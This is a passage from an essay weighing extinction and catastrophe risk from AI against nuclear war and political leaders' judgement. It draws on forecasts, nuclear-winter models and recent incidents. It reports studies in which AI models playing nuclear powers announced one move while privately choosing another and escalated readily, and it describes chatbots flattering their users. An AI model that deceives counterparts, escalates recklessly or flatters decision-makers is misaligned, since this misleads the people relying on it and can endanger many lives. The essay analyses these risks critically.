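| Metaculus, March 2026 | Users of the site | Extinction or near-extinction | By 2100 | No separate figure | About 3% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI experts | Over a tenth of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | No separate figure | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |

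Only Ord and the tournament's forecasters gave separate figures for AI and nuclear war. All of them considered AI at least five times as likely as nuclear war to cause the worst outcome. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but the specialists thought the opposite.

The median expert on the 2026 panel also put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent if AI progresses rapidly, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30 percent. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. If someone used AI to plan a nuclear attack, some experts might count the deaths under AI and others under nuclear war. The figures therefore don't cleanly separate the risk from AI from the risk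 from political leaders' decisions.

### Figures that measure something else

Several recent numbers are not comparable with each other. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, and a single hurricane can cost that much.

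The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed 447 people in late 2025. *450 „expertov" má predpoveď o roku 2036. Ich názor vás nepoteší*, published by interez.sk, reports that 41.2 percent expected another world war by 2036, while 78.5 percent expected nobody to use nuclear weapons in a conflict by then. These shares of respondents shouldn't be read as probabilities. If all 447 had thought a world war had a 45 percent chance, none would have expected one. The article also warns that the respondents were self-selected.

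Individual AI researchers have given much higher figures. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In interviews by the campaigning group Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 percent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at no less than 10 percent, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are not representative, according to smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

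### From a yearly chance to a longer period

A small yearly risk adds up. If h is the chance of a nuclear war in any one year, the chance of getting through that year without one is 1 − h. The chance of getting through n years is (1 − h)^n, so the chance of at least one war in n years is

1 − (1 − h)^n.

Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* puts the yearly nuclear risk at about 0.092 percent, which comes to 8.8 percent over a hundred years.

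The formula can also convert a forecast for a whole period into an annual risk, which helps when two forecasts cover different periods. The nuclear experts' 5 percent by 2045 works out to about 0.25 percent a year, and the superforecasters' 1 percent to about 0.05 percent. This assumes every year is equally dangerous, although 1962 was far more dangerous than 1992.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the outcome. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war that kills at least a tenth of humanity is 0.5 percent a year. Over 25 years this gives

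1 − 0.995^25 = 11.8 percent.

Suppose also that 1 percent of such wars end in extinction. The chance of extinction through nuclear war is then about 0.12 percent. Now suppose that AI has a 6 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe over the same 25 years, and that half of those catastrophes end in extinction. The chance of extinction through AI is then 3 percent. Under these assumptions, nuclear war is almost twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe, but AI is about 25 times as likely to cause extinction.

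The example so far compares AI with all nuclear war, not just war caused by leaders' poor judgement. Some wars would start from a false alarm that even a careful leader would have believed, or from an attack that left no good choice. If poor judgement accounts for half of the war risk, the risk from leaders is 5.9 percent, slightly below AI's 6 percent, and leaders are no longer the more likely cause of catastrophe. The fraction could reasonably be a quarter or three-quarters instead, and some of the AI risk may also be leaders' fault. Knowing the exact chance of nuclear war would therefore not settle whether leaders are the greater danger.

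### The missing estimate

No known survey has asked how likely leaders' poor judgement is to cause a global catastrophe. Such a forecast would be hard to score because, unlike counting war deaths, deciding whether a leader judged badly requires knowing what information and options the leader had. Forecasters could instead estimate how much the chance of a catastrophe would fall if every nuclear state had a careful leader.

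Williams and colleagues described six policies that governments could adopt, and the median expert thought that together they would halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The experts estimated that a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear states would cut the risk by 25 percent, and that reviews by each state of how its weapons might go off by accident or through error would cut it by 20 percent. They gave each of these two policies only a 15 percent chance of adoption.

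If they are right, leaders could remove about half of the risk through decisions they can already make. That share is similar to the one in the invented example, but it measures something different, because the policies would also protect against accidents that were nobody's fault. A leader might also have a good reason to reject a policy, such as distrust of a network that a rival helps to run.

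In the 2026 panel's one forecast about how countries are governed, the median expert saw a roughly 25 percent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. This matters because individual rulers seem to have more influence in autocracies, but the forecast does not cover how well leaders make decisions.

### Famine after a nuclear war

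A large nuclear war would probably kill more people through hunger than through explosions. Sunlight would heat the black smoke from burning cities until it rose into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The smoke could stay there for years, blocking sunlight and shortening growing seasons all over the world, an effect scientists call nuclear winter.

In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate the famine that would follow wars of different sizes.

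| War | Soot in the stratosphere | Immediate deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

By these figures, the two larger wars would far exceed the threshold for a global catastrophe, and the smallest would fall well short of it. Most of the deaths would be in countries that took no part in the war. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, an expert group that reported in October 2026, agrees that the famine would reach every region, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*.

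Critics mostly dispute how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires after a small war between India and Pakistan. In their simulation, most of the smoke stayed low and had little effect on the climate. Robock and his colleagues replied that Reisner's team had modelled an area with too little to burn and stopped the simulation too soon. In 2020 researchers at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the result depended heavily on how much fuel was in the burning area.

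Real fires give mixed evidence about nuclear winter. When Iraqi forces set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, some of the scientists behind the nuclear winter theory expected the smoke to rise high enough to affect the weather across much of Asia, but it stayed low. In 2017, smoke from Canadian forest fires did rise into the stratosphere, partly because sunlight heated it, and stayed there for months. So the mechanism is real, but nobody knows how well it would work over a burning city.

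The famine figures also depend on how people respond. Xia and colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food, and their table counts the people who would starve if everyone else ate enough. The engineer David Denkenberger argues that survivors could prevent many of these deaths by growing seaweed, making sugar from wood and building simple greenhouses. But the crop model leaves out shortages of fertiliser and fuel, which would make the famine worse. Even with little cooling, a war between the United States and Russia could still be a global catastrophe, because the immediate deaths alone come to nearly half the threshold and many countries depend on imported grain and fertiliser.

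### Whether survivors could recover

Even the worst of these famines would leave more than a billion people alive. In the model, Australia still grows enough food for its population, and New Zealand would probably manage too. Survivors would have books, tools, and crops that earlier farmers spent thousands of years improving. The Black Death killed between a third and half of Europe's population in the fourteenth century without destroying its states or its learning.

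There are also reasons to doubt a full recovery. The Black Death, unlike a major war, left buildings and fields intact. People have already used much of the easily reached coal and oil, so a second industrial revolution would be harder than the first. Survivors might fight over food, or live for centuries under rulers worse than those who started the war. But most of these problems would delay recovery rather than prevent it.

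The tournament's forecasts suggest that an AI catastrophe would be much more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction. Dividing the superforecasters' median for extinction by their median for catastrophe gives a chance of about 2 percent for a nuclear catastrophe and about 18 percent for an AI catastrophe. The same calculation for the specialists gives about 7 percent and 25 percent. These estimates are rough, because the two medians in each calculation may come from different people. They fit the argument that a misaligned AI might keep acting against the survivors, while a nuclear war eventually stops.

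The Lancet Commission found that both nuclear conflict and malicious use of AI could cause extinction this century, though the journal's editors called the likelihood of either low. The commission's category of malicious use oddly includes loss of control, which can happen without anyone intending harm. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports that malicious AI could take away about 10.4 billion years of healthy life by 2100, roughly as many as obesity. These totals don't show that obesity would take those years gradually while societies carry on, whereas an AI catastrophe could take them all at once and leave nobody to recover. The commission's figure for obesity also has a stronger basis, since it draws on deaths and illness that doctors have already recorded.

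### Parfit's comparison

How much worse is extinction than a war with few survivors? The philosopher Derek Parfit considered this at the end of his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may remain habitable for about a billion more. If 1 percent of people survive, most of civilisation's history may still lie ahead, and a war that kills everyone would rule that out.

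Parfit compares a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. With a population of eight billion, the second war would kill 80 million more people than the first, or about 1% more. But it would also prevent all future births. If the survivors' descendants would otherwise live for another million years, with 100 million births a year, extinction would prevent 100 trillion lives, more than 12,000 times the present population.

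Some philosophers reply that people who never exist lose nothing, so preventing their lives harms nobody. On that view, killing the last 1 percent is terrible because of what it does to those 80 million people, and the absence of later generations doesn't make it worse. But Parfit's conclusion depends only partly on counting future lives. Extinction would also end science, art and the attempt to make societies fairer, and many people care about these continuing after their own deaths.

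In a 2019 study, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested people's reactions to Parfit's comparison. Most participants thought the larger difference was between peace and the war with few survivors, as Parfit had predicted. Many more agreed with Parfit's own view when the researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences, or told them that the future would be very good. This suggests that people often overlook what extinction would prevent, but it does not show that Parfit is right.

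Parfit's comparison matters most in cases like the invented example, where nuclear war is more likely to kill a tenth of humanity and AI is more likely to kill everyone. Someone who accepts his view should worry far more about AI, even though AI is less likely to cause a catastrophe.

### Buterin's reply

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in June 2022 that AI could be worse than a world war. He had shared an essay on the dangers of AI, and a follower on Twitter suggested that a third world war was probably a bigger risk at the moment. Buterin replied that a really bad world war might kill one or two billion people, mostly by disrupting food supplies, but would not end humanity, while "A bad AI could truly kill off humanity for good" (quoted in Slashdot, *Are Unfriendly AI the Biggest Risk to Humanity?*, 2022).

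Buterin did not really answer his follower, who was talking about which risk was greater at the time. Russia had invaded Ukraine four months earlier, and no existing AI system could have threatened humanity.

Buterin's death toll is lower than the 5.3 billion that Xia and colleagues estimated two months later for a war between the United States and Russia. This does not undermine his argument, because many people would survive even by their estimate. A Slashdot commenter adds that AI would be worse because even the worst dictator wants people to rule over. But Buterin's argument holds only if a world war would not lead to something worse, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

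### How the forecasts have turned out

The tournament included 172 questions, and the answers to 38 short-term ones are now known. The forecasters badly underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave AI systems only a 2.3 percent chance of performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave them 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and specialists gave 24.6 percent.

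These misses are a reason to suspect that the superforecasters' 2022 estimates of AI risk were too low. The 2026 panel's experts put the risk five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, so people who expected slow progress would have seen less danger. But someone who correctly predicted faster progress could still be wrong about what advanced systems will do.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change, though the group's median forecast did somewhat better than individuals. Those who were most accurate in the short term did not hold consistently higher or lower views of the long-term risks, so short-term accuracy does not show whose long-term estimates to believe.

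The organisers paid specialists and superforecasters to exchange arguments for months, hoping that the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to similar estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that this did not happen for most risks.

Forecasts of nuclear war have a mixed record too. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 experts was a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None occurred, though that doesn't prove the estimate wrong, since 20 percent meant an attack was unlikely. But experts probably can't learn to predict nuclear attacks, because none has happened since 1945.

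Forecasts also contradict one another. The tournament's superforecasters put the yearly chance, up to 2050, of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity at about 0.06 percent. Two years later, the superforecasters in the nuclear study put the yearly chance of nuclear weapons killing 10 million people at only about 0.05 percent. Any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the smaller toll must be at least as likely. The two groups may have disagreed, but differences this small can't support a ranking.

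### What the surveys' methods can distort

Only about a tenth of the researchers contacted for the AI Impacts survey replied, and its organisers think it underrepresents those at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. The answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. Respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation, although the two questions sound very similar.

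Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 round for asking directly about extinction, arguing that the question itself promotes the idea. This could have raised some estimates, because people who have never thought about a danger may answer 5 percent to be polite. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that misunderstandings have led critics to underrate the survey's methods. The objection is fair, but it cannot explain why the median doubled in a year unless the question or the mix of respondents also changed.

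Experts may also disagree because of what they have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that those least familiar with the main ideas of AI safety were the least worried about a catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or only worried people may bother to learn them, and the survey results are consistent with both explanations.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of fellow panellists would later say that AI had progressed rapidly by 2030, and the average answer was 23 percent. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after a critic objected. Anyone who wants a single estimate of AI risk from the 2026 panel would need to weight the 2 percent and the 10 percent by the chance of each kind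 of progress, and the 23 percent figure does not measure the chance of rapid progress.

insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, calls the institute's surveys the best attempt its writers know of. It also concedes that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone. The numbers are most useful for showing where people disagree, and for noticing that a ranking changes with the outcome. They are poor evidence for choosing between 4 percent and 2 percent.

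Vague words can do more harm than uncertain numbers, though. In 1961 the American military chiefs gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30 percent chance of success. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", and Williams and colleagues write that he reportedly took this to mean the odds were good. Leaders also act on unstated estimates. In the missile crisis the following year, according to a passage that Carnegie Endowment (2025) quotes, Kennedy's more warlike advisers favoured whatever was most likely to remove the missiles, even at a small risk of disaster. The more cautious ones favoured whatever made nuclear war least likely, even if the missiles might stay.

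## How leadership affects AI risk, and how AI affects leaders' decisions

Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe already includes assumptions about what political leaders will do about AI. He assumed that people would begin to take such dangers more seriously, and wrote that his figures would otherwise have been substantially higher. Anyone who forecasts AI risk has to assume something about governments, so the figure for AI already includes part of the danger from leaders. Nobody can simply add the two risks or rank them.

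### Leadership as a risk factor

A risk factor makes catastrophes more likely without being one itself. Ord compares the idea to smoking in public health. Smoking is not a disease, but it contributes to several. Researchers can therefore ask how much illness would disappear if everyone stopped smoking, as well as how many people each disease kills.

Ord's main example is war between great powers. He has suggested that ruling out such a war this century might remove as much as a tenth of all existential risk. He puts the total risk at 1 in 6, so a tenth is about 1.7 percentage points, some 17 times his estimate for nuclear war alone. Most of the risk from a great-power war would therefore come indirectly. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) explain in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that such a war could push countries to use weapons of mass destruction, or to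 fund new and more dangerous ones.

To measure a factor, Ord compares the risk at the factor's present level with the risk at its best level. If X is an existential catastrophe and the vertical bar means "given", the factor's contribution is

P(X | present level) − P(X | best level).

The same formula works for leadership. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI has an 8 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe under poor leadership and a 2 percent chance under good leadership, and that the two are equally likely. The total risk from AI is then

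0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 2% = 5%.

Suppose good and bad leadership are equally likely, and the risk from AI is 2 percent under good leadership and 8 percent under bad. The total risk is 5 percent. If good leadership were certain, it would be 2 percent, so bad leadership accounts for 3 of the 5 percentage points. Now suppose the risk under good leadership is 7 percent instead. The total rises to 7.5 percent, but bad leadership accounts for only half a point. AI is more dangerous in this case, yet leaders matter much less, perhaps because the technical problem is too hard for any government to help with.

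Leadership's 3 points are part of AI's 5, so the chance of catastrophe is still 5 percent, not 8. Two factors can also overlap. A discovery that made AI safe whoever governed would remove all 5 points, and good leadership would remove 3, but together they could not remove 8, because in some possible futures either one would be enough to prevent the catastrophe, and both figures include those futures.

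The overlap between leadership risk and AI risk also distorts rankings. Suppose AI accounts for 5 points of risk, and better leaders would remove 3 of those points plus 2.5 points of risk from engineered pandemics. Leadership would then account for 5.5 points, which makes it look like the greater danger. But 3 of those 5.5 points are AI risk, so the ranking partly compares AI risk with itself.

The answer also depends on what counts as the best level of leadership. If it means the wisest leaders anyone can imagine, leadership's contribution will be large. If it means the better of two candidates in the next election, the contribution may be tiny, though that is closer to a choice voters have. Several countries are also involved, so a careful American president or Chinese leader may achieve little if the other is reckless.

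### How leaders change the danger from AI

Leaders can race against rival countries or agree on limits with them. Suppose two countries are equally close to building superintelligence, and a year of extra testing would make either country's system much safer. A leader who expects the rival to skip the testing may skip it too, for fear of falling behind. If both leaders reason this way, both countries take a risk that neither would have taken without a rival. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that merely believing there is a race can do harm, because it discourages cooperation and safety precautions and encourages spending on autonomous weapons.

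Defenders of racing argue that somebody will build the technology anyway, and that a careful country with a long lead could slow down near the end. Many Americans assume that their country would give AI better values than China would. That may be a good reason to worry about Chinese surveillance, but a misaligned system would not carry out either government's values. It would also be difficult for each side to check that the other was keeping an agreement. Inspectors could count the missiles that Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to destroy, but it is harder to see what a company is training inside a data centre.

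Leaders can also require safety rules or remove them. In January 2025 Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The new administration argued that such requirements held back American innovation. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) describes similar priorities in other major powers, and US pressure on the European Union to delay or weaken its AI law. Biden's order mainly required companies to disclose information, so revoking it probably did not by itself make any model more dangerous. But a government that does not see test results is less likely to notice a danger early.

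Noticing a danger helps only if the leader acts on it. In the spring of 1941, Joseph Stalin received many warnings that Germany was about to invade the Soviet Union. He dismissed them as disinformation and kept his frontier armies from preparing fully. He had some reason to, because some of the predicted dates had passed without an attack and he feared that visible preparations would provoke one. Leaders face a similar problem with predictions of AI disaster, because earlier false alarms make it tempting to call the next one a hoax.

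Ronald Reagan handled a scientific warning better. Chemists had argued since 1974 that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1987 Reagan backed a treaty to cut their production, over the objections of some of his own officials and before scientists had settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica. His choice was easier than the one a leader faces with AI, though, because chemical companies expected to sell substitutes.

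Starting a war can increase the pressure to use AI before anyone knows how reliable it is. In January 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* reports that after the war with Iran began, he promised that the military was using "every tool of AI". The strategy came before the war, so the war did not cause the military's hurry to adopt AI.

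The Iran war made it harder to stop using an AI system. At about the time it began, Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's model Claude because the company had refused to lift its limits on military use. The military still used Claude in the attack on Iran, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*, and the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. An internal memo suggested that the military was using Anthropic's AI in areas including nuclear weapons and missile defence, as CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports. Trump's reason for the order was not that Claude was unsafe, but a president who discovered a dangerous fault in an AI system during a war would face the same difficulty.

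### The power of companies

AI companies decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it, so their executives may matter more than any political leader. OpenAI decided on its own to halt training and shelve a model in 2026. Large technology companies can also resist governments. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give the example of a 2021 Australian proposal to make online platforms pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, before the two sides reached an agreement.

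Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested how far a company can resist the American government. Claude had until recently been the only AI model permitted in classified settings, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic would not allow the military to use it for mass domestic surveillance or in autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using it for any lawful purpose. When talks failed, Trump issued his ban and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using Claude in military work. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also cancelled Anthropic's contract and turned to OpenAI.

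The Pentagon's defenders can reasonably say that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how a country fights. Critics can answer that the law has barely begun to address autonomous weapons, so a promise to stay within the law permits a great deal. Either way, Anthropic could control only its own sales. It could not stop the government from buying from a competitor, because only a government can impose a limit on every company.

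Companies' choices also affect AI risk, so executives deserve attention as well as political leaders. But political leaders still contribute to that risk unless companies would behave the same way under every government, and companies that spend heavily on lobbying evidently do not expect to.

### Leaders and an unsolved technical problem

Nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend, and no president can solve that problem by decree. This limits how much good leaders can reduce the danger, but they can influence how much time researchers have to solve it before companies build such a system.

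Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers have a 10 percent chance of solving the problem each year. If companies build superintelligence in three years, the chance that researchers will have solved the problem by then is

1 − 0.9^3 = 27 percent.

If humanity has a 10 percent chance each year of becoming ready for superintelligence, and governments delay its arrival from the third year to the tenth, the chance of being ready in time rises from 27 to 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10). But if the problem is so hard that the yearly chance is only 1 percent, the same delay raises the chance from 3 to about 10 percent. Leaders would then have to prevent superintelligence for generations, which would require the cooperation of every country able to build it.

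Leaders would also matter little if the problem were easy, because companies would solve it in time without help. Their influence is greatest when the problem is hard but solvable within a delay that governments could enforce. Public research funding could also help by raising the yearly chance of success. Nobody knows how hard the problem is, so it is unclear whether the invented case with 3 points or the one with half a point is closer to the truth.

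### A false report about a Chinese ship

AI can also make leaders' decisions better or worse, mainly by changing the information they receive. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a human who makes the final decision may still rely on a report that AI helped to write. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, has said that the military could conceivably build AI into the systems that support nuclear decisions, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

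*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on September 18, 2026, describes a false intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed troops were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air, according to Israel National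 News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Officials found the mistake when they looked more closely at the intelligence shortly before the operation was due to begin.

One source said that the report "almost started a war". That is the source's opinion about what China would have done, and boarding a ship need not lead to war. The account depends on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Nobody has disclosed what the ship was carrying. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* adds that it is unclear what checks the report went through, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot's interpretation was wrong. The published accounts do not establish that Trump knew of the planned operation. But if troops had boarded the ship and fighting had broken out, he and Xi would have faced a crisis that began with a false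 report.

Intelligence services made such mistakes long before chatbots existed. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found no such ingredients. AI may make these errors more dangerous by making them faster and harder to spot. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that officials told CNN AI put analysts under pressure to produce intelligence more quickly. Readers of a report in the usual format also have no obvious reason to suspect that a chatbot supplied its main finding.

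There are more opportunities for such errors now. Over 1.3 million people have used the Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, according to TechRadar. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that the government has no single standard for checking AI tools' output, and that several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust these tools without enough scrutiny. Hegseth's defenders argue that AI speeds up decisions in battle and that the United States cannot fall behind China. Neither argument shows that wider access had to come before common rules for checking the results.

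In *The Real Danger Of AI*, Johnstone (2026) uses the episode to argue that AI is dangerous because "stupid and evil" people fully control it, and that this threatens humanity more than a superintelligence escaping control. Her essay is a polemic against American foreign policy, and the example does not fit it well because nobody is known to have wanted a false report, and those in charge did not know they had one. The episode is better evidence that an ordinary AI error and a hasty human decision can together cause a disaster that neither would have caused alone.

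### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026), a scholar of strategy at King's College London, studied what AI models would do if they made the decisions themselves. He had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

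On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also simulated accidents by giving nuclear-level actions a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming more severe than the model had chosen. The opponent could not tell that this was unintended.

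In 95 percent of the games, at least one side crossed the threshold for using tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. The table gives the share of games in which each model crossed each threshold. The wins exclude games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
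| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because accidents escalated its already extreme choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

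GPT-5.2 was usually restrained when it had no deadline, and its opponents took advantage of this. It crossed the tactical threshold in every game that set a deadline. A military that tested such a model only without deadlines could therefore misjudge the advice it would give a president with ten minutes to decide.

The game's rules explain some of this aggression. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game, so making a concession usually meant losing territory. Kennedy and Khrushchev faced no such rule in 1962, and both made concessions. The 95 percent figure may also overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because Payne counts every action at or above the tactical level, and some of the higher ones are only threats. He acknowledges that 21 games is a small sample and that newer models may behave differently. No people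 played the same game, so it is unclear whether humans would have been more cautious under these rules.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, found that models chose nuclear weapons much less often when asked for advice. They wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them crises in which a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions about the scenarios, and the researchers varied which country was seeking advice. They asked each model every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

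In the crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 percent of answers. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies.

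The answers were also inconsistent. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and for 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. These single questions had no opponent, no score and no later turns, which probably explains much of the difference from Payne's results. Neither study shows how a real president would use such advice. Together they suggest that how readily a model escalates depends so much on the setting that a good result in one test is weak evidence of how it would behave in another.

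### AI as an adviser

AI advice can improve people's judgement. In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast real events with help from a chatbot. Those who used an assistant based on a leading model were about a quarter more accurate than those who used a weaker one that gave no forecasts. An assistant designed to give overconfident advice helped about as much as one designed to forecast well, so the benefit may have come partly from discussing the question rather than from the quality of the advice. The participants were not leaders, and wrong forecasts had little consequence for them.

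AI could also give leaders more accurate information. Mao's officials lied about the harvest because he punished those who told the truth, but an AI model has no career to protect. It could check reports from thousands of villages against satellite images and show the ruler that the figures were impossible.

Other research suggests that leaders might not use such advice well. Defense One (2026) describes a study from the Wharton business school in which people spent less and less time checking a model's answers, and relied on its judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". The article also includes a warning that AI tools can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions. Petrov relied partly on such intuition when he judged the 1983 warning to be false.

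Flattery is a further problem. Researchers at Princeton found that chatbots tended to agree with their users, which gave people false confidence and kept them within their existing biases, according to Defense One. Suppose, with invented figures, that a president thinks a plan has a 50 percent chance of being right. An honest adviser approves of 80 percent of good plans and 30 percent of bad ones. If this adviser approves, the president should raise the estimate to

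(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 73 percent.

A flattering chatbot approves of nearly every plan, good or bad, so its approval is no evidence that a plan will work. A president who gave a plan a 50 percent chance of success before consulting it should still give it 50 percent afterwards. If the president mistakes the chatbot for an honest adviser, he or she becomes more confident without having learned anything. Courtiers have always flattered rulers, but the same chatbot could flatter the president, the defence secretary and the analysts who brief them both, and their agreement would then look like independent confirmation.

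Leaders can also help spread falsehoods made with AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists criticises Trump for sharing AI-generated videos about "medbeds", imaginary devices from a conspiracy theory, and notes that Russia and China have used faked videos in disinformation campaigns. A leader who fills public debate with such material makes it harder for citizens, and perhaps for the leader's own staff, to recognise a true warning.

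The effect of an AI adviser depends partly on who uses it. A leader who welcomes disagreement can tell a model to find the flaws in a plan, while one who wants approval can keep asking until an answer supports the plan. If a model recommended a nuclear threat in one of every five answers, and the answers were independent, a president who asked five times would have a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8^5) of getting that recommendation at least once.

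## AI as a means for leaders to seize and keep power

A leader who takes advice from AI still needs soldiers to fight, officials to collect taxes and workers to keep the power stations running. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn the newspapers. Some writers on AI risk think the worst outcome would be a bad leader whose AI systems do exactly what he tells them, because he would no longer depend on anyone who could refuse.

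### Why rulers need other people

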